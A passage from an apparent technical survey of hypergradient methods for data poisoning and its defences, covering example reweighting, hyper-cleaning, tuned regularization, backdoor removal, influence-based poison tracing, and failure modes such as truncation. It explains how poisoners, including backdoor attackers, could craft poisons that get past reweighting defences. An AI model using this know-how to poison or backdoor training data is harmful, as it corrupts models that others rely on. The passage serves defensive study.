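The theory behind the newest method is less convincing. Influence estimates extrapolate from small changes, and removing the entire dataset is the largest change possible. Tan and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but for this case it includes a term $T^2 g$, where $T$ is the number of training steps and $g$ is the largest gradient norm. Two runs of plain gradient descent from the same start can't end more than $2T\eta g$ apart, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At any normal learning rate this is smaller than $T^2 g$, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. The formula also looks incomplete as printed, because it consists entirely of products of curvature and gradients, while an example's effect after a single training step depends only on its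 gradient.

So the method's success may depend less on accurate influence estimates than one would expect from its name. On CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class, the objective alone scored 52.2%, compared with 47.7% for trajectory matching and 55.0% for its difficulty-aligned version. The score rose to 57.4% when Tan and colleagues also started from real images, learned the labels, and chose checkpoints on a schedule similar to that of difficulty-aligned matching.

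## Reweighting and regularization as defences built on the same gradient

A poisoner uses a hypergradient to find the change to a training example that does the most damage. A defender can use nearly the same calculation to decide how much to discount that example. Let $a_i$ be the weight on example $x_i$, $\ell_i$ its loss, and $v = H^{-1}\nabla_w F$ the vector from the implicit formula. Then

$$\frac{dF}{da_i} = -v^\top \nabla_w \ell_i(x_i), \qquad \frac{dF}{dx_i} = a_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\Big[-v^\top \nabla_w \ell_i(x_i)\Big]$$

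where the derivative on the right holds $v$ and the model fixed. The expression in brackets is the defender's hypergradient. So when an availability poisoner moves $x_i$ in the direction that raises $F$, the case for lowering the weight on $x_i$ gets stronger. In the one-parameter model, the hypergradient for the weight on the 6 was 0.234. Each unit that a poisoner adds to the 6 initially increases it by 0.0625, which is exactly the poisoner's own hypergradient.

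These defences work only if the poisoner and the defender care about the same $F$. This is roughly true of an availability poisoner and a defender with a clean validation set. But a targeted poisoner's $F$ is the loss on one chosen input, which the defender usually doesn't know.

### Hyper-cleaning

Franceschi and colleagues introduced data hyper-cleaning as a test of hypergradients under constraints. They imagined someone with a badly labelled dataset and enough time to correct only part of it. The corrected part becomes the validation set, and every remaining example gets a weight $a_i$:

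$$\min_{a}\; F(w_T(a)) \qquad \text{with } 0 \le a_i \le 1, \quad \sum_i a_i \le R$$

Here $w_T(a)$ is the model after $T$ steps of training on the weighted examples. The limit $R$ on the total weight pushes many weights to exactly zero. After optimizing the weights by unrolling, they discarded the zero-weight examples and retrained on the remaining examples plus the validation set.

The hyper-cleaning experiment used 5,000 MNIST digits for training, half of them with wrong labels, and another 5,000 correctly labelled digits for validation. A linear classifier trained on all of this data reached 87.74% accuracy. Hyper-cleaning raised this to about 90.1%, close to the 90.46% of a classifier trained with every mislabelled example removed. It identified the wrong labels with an F1 score of about 0.92 (the score combines the share of wrong labels caught with the share of flagged labels that were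 in fact wrong, and 1 is perfect). It discarded mostly mislabelled examples at first and some good ones later, while test accuracy kept improving.

They concede that the set-up may not be realistic, and a clean set as large as the dirty one is generous. They also leave out the obvious comparison with training on the 5,000 clean digits alone.

Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, repeated the task of finding bad labels to see how rough the hypergradient could be. They trained for 100 steps but backpropagated through only the last few. Backpropagating through one step gave an F1 score of 0.85 and test accuracy of 87.5%. Five steps gave 0.89 and 88.05%, almost the same as all 100 (0.88 and 88.33%), in about half the time. The weights had not reached a true optimum, but this hardly affected how well the method found bad labels.

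The benchmark has changed little since. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) still uses MNIST with half the labels corrupted, though with 50,000 training digits. *Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) uses a language model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and replaces some of the answers in its training data with empty strings. This problem is larger, but in both papers the corruption is not designed to get past the data-cleaning method.

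### Choosing weights at every training step

Hyper-cleaning needs a training run for every update of the example weights. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) fit the procedure into one run by choosing new weights for each batch. They wanted to avoid rules based on an example's loss, because these rules conflict. When labels are noisy, low-loss examples are more likely to be correct, but when some classes are rare, high-loss examples are often the ones the model most needs.

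Their rule follows from unrolling a single step. Suppose training has reached parameters $w_t$. Give every example in the batch a trial weight $\epsilon_i$, and imagine one step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\hat{w}(\epsilon) = w_t - \eta \sum_i \epsilon_i \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

The derivative of the trusted loss $F$ with respect to one trial weight, at $\epsilon = 0$, is

$$\frac{\partial F(\hat{w}(\epsilon))}{\partial \epsilon_i} = -\eta\, \nabla F(w_t)^\top \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

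At $\epsilon = 0$ the imagined step leaves the parameters unchanged, so both gradients are evaluated at their current values. A gradient descent step on $\epsilon$ then gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $\nabla F^\top \nabla \ell_i$, so an example gains weight if its gradient points the same way as the gradient on trusted data. Ren and colleagues set negative weights to zero, rescale the others to sum to one, and take the real training step with those weights. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

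The rule favours the same kind of gradient alignment that *Witches' Brew* builds into its poisons. Like that attack, it omits the inverse Hessian, so it ignores effects beyond the next training step.

The one-parameter model illustrates the effect of that omission. In this example, the data points are 1, 2 and 6, the trusted value is 2, and there is no weight decay.

| Current $w$ | Trusted gradient | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 6 |
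|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-2$ | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 2.25 | $0.25$ | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

Early in training, the outlier gets most of the weight because its gradient moves the model in the right direction and is the largest. Once the model has passed 2, the outlier gets no weight. The weights measure how useful an example is at that moment, not whether it is correct.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of label noise, each at 40%. With uniform noise, a wrong label could be any class, and they had 1,000 clean images in total. With background noise, every wrong label was the same class, and they had 10 clean images per class. They used a different network for each kind of noise, so the accuracies below are comparable only within a column.

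| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the clean images | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, random weights gave all but one point of the improvement that learned weights gave, which weakens the case for learning them. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regularizer. Learned weights have a clearer advantage under background noise, where the errors are systematic. A poisoner's errors are also systematic, so background noise is the more relevant test, though still a mild one.

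### Regularization that responds to the attack

Another defence keeps every example at full weight and tunes the regularization instead. Studies of poisoning had usually fixed the regularization in advance. But a victim who tunes it on trusted data will retune it after the poisoned examples are added, and the best setting will have changed.

Evaluating attacks at a fixed weight decay can mislead, as a variation on the one-parameter model shows. Suppose the attacker can place the third data point anywhere from 0 to 10. With weight decay fixed at $\lambda = 1$, moving it to 10 gives $w^* = 3.25$ and moving it to 0 gives $w^* = 0.75$. Both are 1.25 away from the correct value of 2, so the two attacks look equally effective, each with a loss of 0.78. If the victim retunes $\lambda$, the first attack fails completely, because $\lambda = 3.5$ brings $w^*$ back to 2. The second attack still works,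 because weight decay can only shrink $w^*$, which is already too small. The victim's best option is $\lambda = 0$, which gives $w^* = 1$ and a loss of 0.5. Fixing $\lambda$ therefore overstates both attacks and hides the fact that an attacker who expects retuning would choose the second.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, therefore optimize the poisons $P$ and the regularization $\lambda$ together:

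$$\min_{\lambda}\, \max_{P}\; F(w^*(\lambda, P)) \qquad \text{where} \qquad w^*(\lambda, P) = \arg\min_w L(w, \lambda, P)$$

One unrolled training run gives the hypergradients for both the poisons and the regularization. The algorithm then updates the poisons by gradient ascent and the regularization by gradient descent. Muñoz-González led the 2017 work that brought back-gradients into poisoning, and this algorithm uses the same technique for both attack and defence. To represent the worst case, it assumes the attacker knows everything, including the trusted validation set.

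In one experiment, a small network was trained on 512 examples to tell dogs from fish. With almost no regularization, replacing 16.6% of the examples with poisons raised the test error to 12%. With learned regularization, the error rose moderately and levelled off once poisons made up 10% of the data. Very strong fixed regularization also resisted the attack, but made the model less accurate when there was no attack.

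A larger study, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), used three two-class image tasks with 5,000 training examples each and up to 35% poisoned data. For logistic regression, the learned regularization strength rose with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off, so it can compensate for an attack only up to a point. Regularization chosen by cross-validation on clean data gave little protection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that a 2015 study by Xiao and others, which found regularized linear classifiers very vulnerable, was too pessimistic because it held the regularization strength constant.

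They also gave each layer of a neural network its own regularization. The learned values rose faster in the later layers, which suggests that the attack affects those layers more. This difference faded under very strong attacks. Separate values gave about the same test error as a single shared value, so they are more useful for diagnosis than for protection.

The formula's "worst case" lets the attacker respond to the defender's setting, whereas a real victim tunes after the poisons are in place. In the one-parameter example, the formula's solution is $\lambda = 1$ with a loss of 0.78, while a victim who tunes last has a loss of at most 0.5. In practice, the algorithm updates both sides at once and may stop at a local solution, so its results do not set a firm upper limit on the damage, and a stronger attack may exist.

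### Removing a backdoor with 100 clean images

Sometimes the defender receives a model that someone else has already trained on poisoned data. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, try to remove a backdoor from such a model using a small set of clean examples. Their method, I-BAU, looks for the trigger $\delta$ that does the most harm when added to every clean image, and adjusts the parameters $w$ to resist it:

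$$\min_w\, \max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i + \delta,\, y_i;\, w)$$

The levels differ from those in the rest of the field. The inner problem is the search for a trigger, and the outer variable is the model itself. Writing $G$ for the average loss in the formula, the hypergradient is

$$\nabla_w G + \Big(\frac{d\delta}{dw}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta G$$

The second term accounts for how the worst trigger changes as the model changes. Earlier defences of this type ignored it and solved the two problems separately. Ignoring the term is harmless if the search finds an exact maximum inside the size limit, because $\nabla_\delta G$ is then zero, but real searches stop early. When Zeng and colleagues simply alternated between finding a trigger and training against it, the results varied widely over 20 runs.

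I-BAU estimates $d\delta/dw$ by implicit differentiation, which is a little odd, since the formula assumes a condition that would make the term unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is good enough, just as second-order optimizers can work with an inaccurate Hessian. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its results. It usually matched or beat the best of six other defences. For backdoors aimed at a single class, it was more than 13 times faster than the most efficient alternative. It still worked with only 100 clean examples, when none of the others gave acceptable results.

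I-BAU allows for several triggers and several target classes, and assumes only that a trigger is a pattern of limited size added to the input. *Witches' Brew* changes the label the model assigns to one unaltered image. This attack needs no trigger, so I-BAU's search would have none to find.

Two later defences apply bilevel optimization to choosing data. Meta-Sift (Zeng and others, 2022) tries to find a clean subset of a poisoned dataset, using the fact that a model trained only on clean examples tends to have a high loss on corrupted ones. SEAL (Shen and others, 2024) protects a language model's safety training, which later fine-tuning can undo. It learns to rank the fine-tuning examples so that a model trained on the high-ranked ones still does well on a separate set of safe responses. Meta-Sift tries to produce the trusted data that most of the other defences need at the start, whereas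 SEAL needs its safe set in advance.

### What a trusted set can and can't measure

If better hypergradients help poisoners, they should help defenders too. Defenders have an advantage because they can differentiate through the real training run instead of a proxy. But a hypergradient's usefulness is limited by its outer objective, and the defender's objective depends on having clean data.

Ren and colleagues argue that this can't be avoided, because one cannot define which training examples are bad without an unbiased reference. A small reference set may be enough. In their background-noise test on CIFAR-10, using only 15 clean images lowered accuracy by about two points compared with larger sets, and using more than 100 gave no further gain.

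A small trusted set is easier to check by hand, but each example in it has more influence on the weights. In the one-parameter model at $w = 2.25$, changing the trusted value from 2 to 3 moves all of the weight to the outlier. An attacker who can corrupt the trusted set can make the defence upweight the poisons, and so doesn't need to evade it.

More trusted data does not always help. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied the size of the validation set for logistic regression. With learned regularization, a smaller set gave lower test error on two of the three tasks and higher error on the third. Their attacker optimizes against the same validation set, so a larger set also helps the attacker make poisons that work on new data. A defender who can keep the set secret should do better.

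A targeted attack poses a different problem, because even a perfectly clean validation set may not reveal it. MetaPoison, for instance, changed the label the model predicted for its target while overall accuracy hardly moved. If the validation loss hardly moves either, the defender's hypergradient provides almost no signal for identifying the poisoned examples.

### Attackers who expect the reweighting

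The tests of hyper-cleaning and one-step reweighting used random label errors or unbalanced classes. A poisoner who knows about the defence can try to create examples that it will accept, and the one-step rule shows when this is possible.

Let $\hat{g}$ and $\hat{t}$ be unit vectors in the directions of the gradient on trusted data and the gradient of the attacker's loss, and let $\phi$ be the angle between them. A poison whose gradient is $\hat{g} + \hat{t}$ has an inner product of $1 + \cos\phi$ with each vector, which is positive unless the two are exactly opposite. The poison therefore gets a positive weight and also moves the model towards the attacker's goal.

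An availability attacker wants to raise the trusted loss itself, so the attacker's and defender's directions are exactly opposite and no single step can serve both. One-step reweighting is therefore a sensible defence against availability poisoning, at least when the attacker needs every step to do harm. Against targeted poisoning, it has a weakness that a better hypergradient cannot fix, because a single step can serve both attacker and defender. The attacker still has to find a valid image whose gradient does this and keep it aligned throughout training, which may be hard when the image can change only slightly.

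Some variants are easier to attack. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a 2019 method that learns a function that maps an example's training loss to its weight. If the weight depends on the loss alone, a correctly labelled poison with an ordinary loss gets the same weight as a clean example.

### Finding the poisons afterwards

A defender who discovers one wrong prediction can try to use influence functions to trace it back to the training examples responsible, but the standard versions often fail in practice. Li, Li and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) tested two of them in *Delta-Influence*, TRAK and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian and has also been used on language models. Flagging the examples with the highest scores caught few of the poisons and many clean examples.

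Catching only some of the poisons often does not stop the attack. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even a simple backdoor survived retraining after a random half of the poisons was removed. Another study tested unlearning algorithms, which try to erase the effect of chosen examples from a trained model, against *Witches' Brew*. The algorithms failed even when given the full list of poisons, and only retraining without the poisons worked.

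Their remedy is to look at how influence changes instead of how large it is:

1. Start with one test image that the model gets wrong because of the attack, and compute the influence of every training example on that prediction.
2. Give the image a random label and alter it slightly, for example by blurring or rotating it, and compute the influences again.
3. Repeat this with several different alterations.
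4. Flag the training examples whose influence drops sharply in nearly all of the repetitions.

The poisons work by linking a particular kind of image to a particular wrong label, so breaking that link sharply reduces their influence. Clean examples show no consistent pattern. Any single alteration produces some false alarms, so the method requires many alterations to agree.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR images with three attacks: *Witches' Brew*, a visible patch, and a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Poisons made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and, for most attacks, 0.25% of CIFAR-100. Of the six detection methods compared, Delta-Influence led to the best removal of the attack in every setting. It is built on EK-FAC, so the improvement came from making better use of the same influence estimates rather than from a more accurate hypergradient.

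The defence has not been tested against poisons designed to keep their influence under blurring and relabelling. Its thresholds also need tuning, and a defender facing an unfamiliar attack may have no suitable examples for this. Most importantly, the defender must know of at least one prediction that the attack has changed. Repeated use of a backdoor will probably reveal one, but a targeted attack on a single input may not be discovered until it has already succeeded.

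## When following the hypergradient fails

Poisoners and defenders both use the hypergradient to predict how a trained model will respond to a change in its training data. This prediction can be badly wrong even when the software computes every derivative correctly. Someone tuning hyperparameters will catch such an error when they retrain the model, but it can make a poisoner's whole attack fail.

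### Truncation

In the one-parameter model, one gradient step of size 0.1 from $w = 0$ gives $w = 0.9$. Differentiating through that step gives a hypergradient of $-0.11$ for each data point, while the value for the fully trained model is $+0.0625$. An availability poisoner who relied on the one-step value would lower the data points. But lowering any one of them by 1 moves the fully trained $w$ from 2.25 to exactly 2, which gives the victim a perfect model.

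For the weight decay $\lambda$, the one-step hypergradient is exactly 0, because weight decay shrinks the parameter in proportion to its size and the parameter starts at zero. The signs become correct at the fifth step, when $w$ passes 2 and the hypergradient is 0.017 for each data point and $-0.028$ for $\lambda$.

Here the training run itself was short. Training fully and then backpropagating through only the last $K$ steps is much safer in this example. With the model at 2.25 and $K = 1$, the hypergradient is 0.025 for each data point and $-0.056$ for $\lambda$. Both have the right sign and are 40% of their true values.

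Shaban and colleagues proved that this holds more widely. If the outer objective doesn't depend directly on $z$, even $K = 1$ can lead to a point where the true hypergradient is zero, provided that training runs long enough with small enough steps. They also constructed a problem with a direct gradient in which truncation never reaches such a point. Their results assume that the loss curves upward in every direction around the solution. If the loss curves upward only around the last few steps, their error bound includes a factor that doubles with every omitted step. For a 100-step run truncated to five steps, that factor is $2^{96}$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

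With many parameters, truncation also distorts the hypergradient's direction. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) shows that backpropagating through $K$ steps near a minimum has about the same effect as adding $1/(\eta K)$ to every curvature before inverting the Hessian. If $\eta = 1$ and the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, ten steps capture the model's full response in the steep direction but less than 10% of it in the flat one.

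Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied how this neglect of flat directions affects learning rates, using a toy problem with a noisy quadratic loss and 1,000 parameters. Lowering the learning rate dampens random fluctuations along the steep directions, so the loss falls at once. It also slows progress along the flat directions, but that harm appears only later. A greedy schedule, which always used the learning rate and momentum that were best for the next step, gave a final loss of 63.86. Even the best constant settings gave 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the whole run gave 4.25. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, and without noise the greedy schedule did as well as the optimized one.

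Wu and colleagues found the same bias in neural networks. They tuned a decaying learning rate for a small MNIST network over horizons of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps left a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the schedule tuned for the full run, though the classification errors differed less. When they tried removing the noise by using a single batch for the whole lookahead, the learning rates became far too large and training was unstable.

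The problem in these experiments was the outer objective, which scored the model after 100 steps although the engineer cared about its state after 20,000. The derivatives were exact. Short horizons do less harm when the hypergradient is used to tune other hyperparameters. Vicol and colleagues note, for example, that greedy tuning of regularization has often worked.

Feng, Vedantam and Kempe (2023), in *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation*, distilled CIFAR-10 into ten images per class. Full unrolling, which backpropagates through the whole training run, gave unstable hypergradients that varied widely between random initializations. Backpropagating through only the last steps gave faster progress at first but lower final accuracy. They attribute the lower accuracy to leaving out the early steps, when a network learns fastest.

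Their solution was to move the window at each update. They pick a random stopping point $N$, train a fresh network for $N$ steps, and backpropagate through only the last $M$. This gave better images than either fixed method, and the best results to date on most of their benchmarks. They describe the result as a random sample of the full hypergradient, but this is only loosely true because each update evaluates the network at step $N$ instead of at the end. The method therefore favours images that help at every stage of training. MetaPoison's staggered networks serve much the same purpose in poisoning.

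### Non-smooth training

An exact hypergradient through a full training run gives the effect of an infinitesimal change, and it can be useless for any change large enough to matter. Suppose a model has the loss $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2 - zw$, where $z$ is a small pull from a poisoned example. The loss has minima near $-1$ and 1, and training starts between them at $w = 0$. After 100 steps of size 0.1, the derivative $dw/dz$ at $z = 0$ is about 13,800. It predicts that setting $z$ to 0.001 will move $w$ by almost 14, but $w$ moves by only about 1, to the minimum near 1.

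Away from zero, the derivative instead underestimates how far a change in $z$ can move the model. At $z = -0.1$ the model ends up in the left-hand valley and the derivative is 0.44. A poisoner who wanted to move the model to 1 would conclude from this derivative that $z$ has to rise by almost 5, when a little over 0.1 is enough.

Large values arise because unrolling multiplies the derivative by $I - \eta H_t$ at every step, and this factor is greater than 1 wherever the loss curves downward. With a curvature of $-5$, like the one Schioppa and colleagues measured in an image classifier, and a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 1.5. After about 220 such steps, the product would exceed the largest single-precision number, and the software would return infinity.

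Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give infinite hypergradients, and that the finite ones are mostly unhelpful. They connect this to a lack of smoothness. A function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, in which case a gradient step of size $1/\beta$ is certain not to make things worse. Checking this directly would mean comparing every possible $z$, so they define a cheaper measure called metasmoothness. Let $f(z)$ be the score after training with $z$, $v$ a direction, and $h$ a small number:

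$$S = \left|\frac{\Delta(z+hv) - \Delta(z)}{h}\right|, \qquad \Delta(z) = \frac{f(z+hv) - f(z)}{h}$$

Computing $S$ takes three training runs and no hypergradient. A large $S$ means the slope changes abruptly. In the two-valley example, with $w$ itself as the score, $S$ is about 100 at $z = 0$ for $h = 0.1$.

The size of $S$ is hard to interpret, and it depends on the outer objective as well as on training. Engstrom and colleagues therefore use a second version that looks only at the trained parameters:

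1. Train with the original $z$ to get the parameters $w^{(0)}$.
2. Add a small random perturbation $hv$ to $z$ and train again with the same data order and other random choices, to get $w^{(1)}$.
3. Add the same perturbation once more and train again to get $w^{(2)}$.
4. Score each parameter $+1$ if it moved in the same direction both times and $-1$ if it reversed, then average the scores, weighting each by the parameter's overall change $|w^{(2)} - w^{(0)}|$.

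| Parameter | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | $+1$ | 0.4 |
| Second | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | $-1$ | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | $-0.1$ | $-0.3$ | $+1$ | 0.3 |

The result in this made-up case is $(0.4 - 0.1 + 0.3)/0.8 = 0.75$. The scale runs from $-1$ to 1, and in this version higher values indicate more smoothness.

The test is crude because it ignores how far each parameter moves. The two-valley model gets a perfect score of 1 at $z = 0$, although the first perturbation moves it by 1.05 and the second by only 0.04. A parameter that moves away and then returns to its starting point has a weight of zero. The reason to use the test is therefore that it predicts whether hypergradient steps will work.

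To check this, Engstrom and colleagues trained many variants of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with the pixels of 1,000 training images as the outer variable. These design changes consistently raised metasmoothness:

- making the network wider
- placing batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, before the activation functions instead of after them
- scaling down the network's final output

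Batch size also mattered. For their poisoning experiment, they also replaced max pooling with average pooling and scaled down the last layer's output by a factor of 10. The smoothest variants were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

They then used hypergradients to raise the validation loss of variants with different metasmoothness. Smoother training let them raise the loss more, and the relationship was strong. But they measured it for one small architecture and one kind of outer variable, using a single direction at a single starting point. A language model may need different changes.

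### Many solutions to one training problem

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data in infinitely many ways. The inner problem then has a set of solutions $\mathcal{S}(z)$, and $w^*(z)$ is no longer a function. The loss is flat along this set, so the Hessian has no inverse. The usual substitutes for the inverse are a damped inverse and the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest parameter change that satisfies the implicit equation.

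The solution that training reaches depends on the parameters it starts from, and Vicol and colleagues compare two common ways of choosing them. Cold-start methods retrain from the same initial parameters after every change to $z$. Warm-start methods continue from the current parameters, which takes much less compute.

The difference shows up in a model with two weights that predicts $w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2$. The real data are the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both with the answer 1, so the right weights are $(1, 1)$. A distiller keeps a single synthetic example, also with the answer 1. Training from zero weights on $(1, 0)$ gives the weights $(1, 0)$. If the distiller then moves the example to $(0, 1)$ and continues training, the weights become $(1, 1)$ and the model fits both real examples. But training from zero weights on the final example alone gives $(0, 1)$, which fits only one of the real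 examples.

Vicol and colleagues found the same effect when they distilled real images and used simple models for the inner problem. The table gives accuracy on the original data.

| Method | MNIST, 1 image | MNIST, 10 images | CIFAR-10, 1 image | CIFAR-10, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% | 17.6% | 46.9% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% | 50.3% | 59.8% |
| Retraining on the warm-start images | 12.9% | 17.1% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

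A model trained on a single synthetic image reached 90.8% accuracy on ten digits because the image's label kept changing during training, so the model learned all the classes in turn. The final image and label were almost useless by themselves. Learned data augmentation failed in the same way. On MNIST, a model trained jointly with its augmentation reached 92.8% accuracy, but retraining with the final augmentation gave 9.2%.

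Someone tuning hyperparameters may be happy to keep the jointly trained model, though Vicol and colleagues warn that it can overfit the validation set. But distilled or poisoned data need to work when someone else trains a model from scratch, so a warm-start result can be almost meaningless for these uses.

There can also be many equally good values of $z$. For quadratic objectives, Vicol and colleagues prove that cold-start optimization with exact hypergradients finds the one closest to its starting point. In their regression experiment, optimization with truncated or damped hypergradients also found valid solutions, but with larger values than necessary. This suggests that a targeted poisoner who starts from ordinary images and uses rough hypergradients may succeed but alter the images more than needed, which makes the attack easier to spot.

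Another approach is to decide in advance which inner solution to use. The optimistic rule takes the member of $\mathcal{S}(z)$ with the best outer objective, and the pessimistic rule takes the one with the worst. Vicol and colleagues doubt that either rule is useful for hyperparameters, since most training algorithms aren't designed to find either solution. In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) defend the optimistic rule for cases such as data reweighting, where models with nearly the same training loss can perform very differently on validation data.

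They assume that the inner solutions form one smooth, connected set, and prove that the hypergradient exists wherever exactly one of these solutions is best. Where two solutions tie for best, a tiny change in $z$ can change which one is best, and the outer objective has a kink. In one of their examples, $\mathcal{S}(z)$ is a circle and the outer objective has infinitely many kinks in any interval around zero.

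Their method samples $N$ solutions with low training loss, keeps the one with the best outer objective, and computes the hypergradient there with the pseudoinverse. Part of the bound on the selection error shrinks like $N^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the solution set. With $k = 100$, halving that part takes $2^{100}$ times as many samples, and a large network's solution set could have millions of dimensions. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use, and the method has to be judged by experiments.

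To learn how heavily to weight each source of fine-tuning data for large language models, Masiha and colleagues used a variant that needs less computation. With equal training budgets, it gave the best scores on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, it was best or competitive. It also gave the lowest test loss when they mixed two data sources for GPT-2. Since the variant does not compute the full hypergradient, these results are stronger evidence for selecting a good solution before updating than for the formula.

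Optimistic selection makes sense for a curator, who can choose which trained model to release. A poisoner who relied on it would be assuming that the victim will pick the solution most favourable to the attack, which the victim has no reason to do.

### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions raise a similar problem, since they describe a solution near the current parameters. Bae and colleagues worked out what the damped formula estimates in a neural network and named it the proximal Bregman response function. Let $w^s$ be the parameters where training stopped, whether or not it had converged, and $f_w(x)$ the model's output. Removing an amount $\varepsilon$ of weight from the example $x$ leads to the solution of

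$$\min_w \;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i\big(f_w(x_i),\, f_{w^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell(x; w) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - w^s\|^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on a training example has moved. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared difference between the old and new outputs. The first term has the same effect as training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the labels. The second term raises the loss on the removed example, and the third, which comes from the damping $\rho$, keeps the parameters close to their current values.

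Suppose training in the one-parameter model stops after one step, with $w$ at 0.9, and the weight on the 6 is then lowered from 1 to 0.9. The influence formula without damping and the objective above both give a new $w$ of 0.77. But if training continues with the new weight, $w$ rises to 2.15, because it was still rising when training stopped. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance and argue that the influence estimate is more useful for judging an example's importance. A poisoner, however, has to predict the effect of everything the victim does.

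Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and, for each, deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with the actual changes in test loss, defined in three ways.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the current parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $-0.55$ | 0.22 | 0.98 |
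| LeNet | $-0.19$ | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | $-0.16$ | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | $-0.28$ | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions is a small sample, and for LeNet the rank correlation was only 0.52, so a few examples may account for much of the agreement there, though the pattern is still hard to dismiss. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the error from linear extrapolation, which matters for poisoners who alter hundreds.

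Researchers have adopted this interpretation when applying influence functions to language models, including in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this response. That is right for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but predicting the effect of deleting the example still requires extrapolation.

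Schioppa and colleagues explain why the estimates become less accurate as training continues. Two runs with slightly different losses can drift apart until a linear approximation no longer describes the gap, even if both use the same random choices. The estimates were still useful over short periods, and a few fine-tuning steps on the influential examples corrected wrong predictions in language and vision models.

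### Protecting the victim or slowing the attacker

A failure protects the victim only if the attacker can't avoid it by using more computing power or a better proxy. Truncation offers little protection because the attacker chooses how many steps to unroll, and MetaPoison succeeded with only two by averaging over many networks.

Training that is far from metasmooth gives a victim little extra protection, because the attacker can compute hypergradients on a smoother proxy. Engstrom and colleagues' poisons kept most of their effect when moved to standard training. Deliberately making training less smooth would also hurt the victim, who could no longer use hypergradients to clean the data.

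Training can reach many different solutions, which gives the victim more protection because the attacker does not know the random seed that helps decide which one it reaches. This can defeat poisons made for a single network, but it is less effective against poisons made by averaging over many initializations, like MetaPoison's.

Training from scratch helps protect a victim against poisons based on influence functions, but briefly fine-tuning a public model does not. An attacker who unrolls the proxy's training avoids the mismatch in either case.

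Keeping the inner loss secret doesn't always prevent hypergradient estimation. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) estimates hypergradients without access to that loss or the procedure that minimizes it. Its method, LeGo-BiO, changes one entry of $z$, observes the new inner solution, and divides the change in the solution by the change in the entry. It then combines the result with the ordinary gradient of the outer objective. In tests that included weighting data for language-model alignment, LeGo-BiO was competitive with methods that use the inner loss.

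To use finite differences against a victim, an attacker would need to see the trained parameters and obtain a new inner solution for every entry of $z$. That might be feasible for the mixing weights of a few data sources. For 3 million pixel values, each update would take 3 million training runs, and the victim's random seeds would add noise to every difference. Secrecy therefore rules out this method for image poisoning, but an attacker who can train a similar proxy model doesn't need it.

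## Computing hypergradients for large models

A proxy can be smaller than the victim's model, but a hypergradient for even a modest language model takes a lot of memory. Adam, the usual optimizer for large language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, so the training state of a model with a billion parameters consists of three billion numbers, or 12 GB at four bytes each. Saving the state at every step of a 10,000-step training run would take 120 TB. Researchers avoid this by recomputing old states when they need them, or by accepting a less exact hypergradient.

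### Replaying the training run

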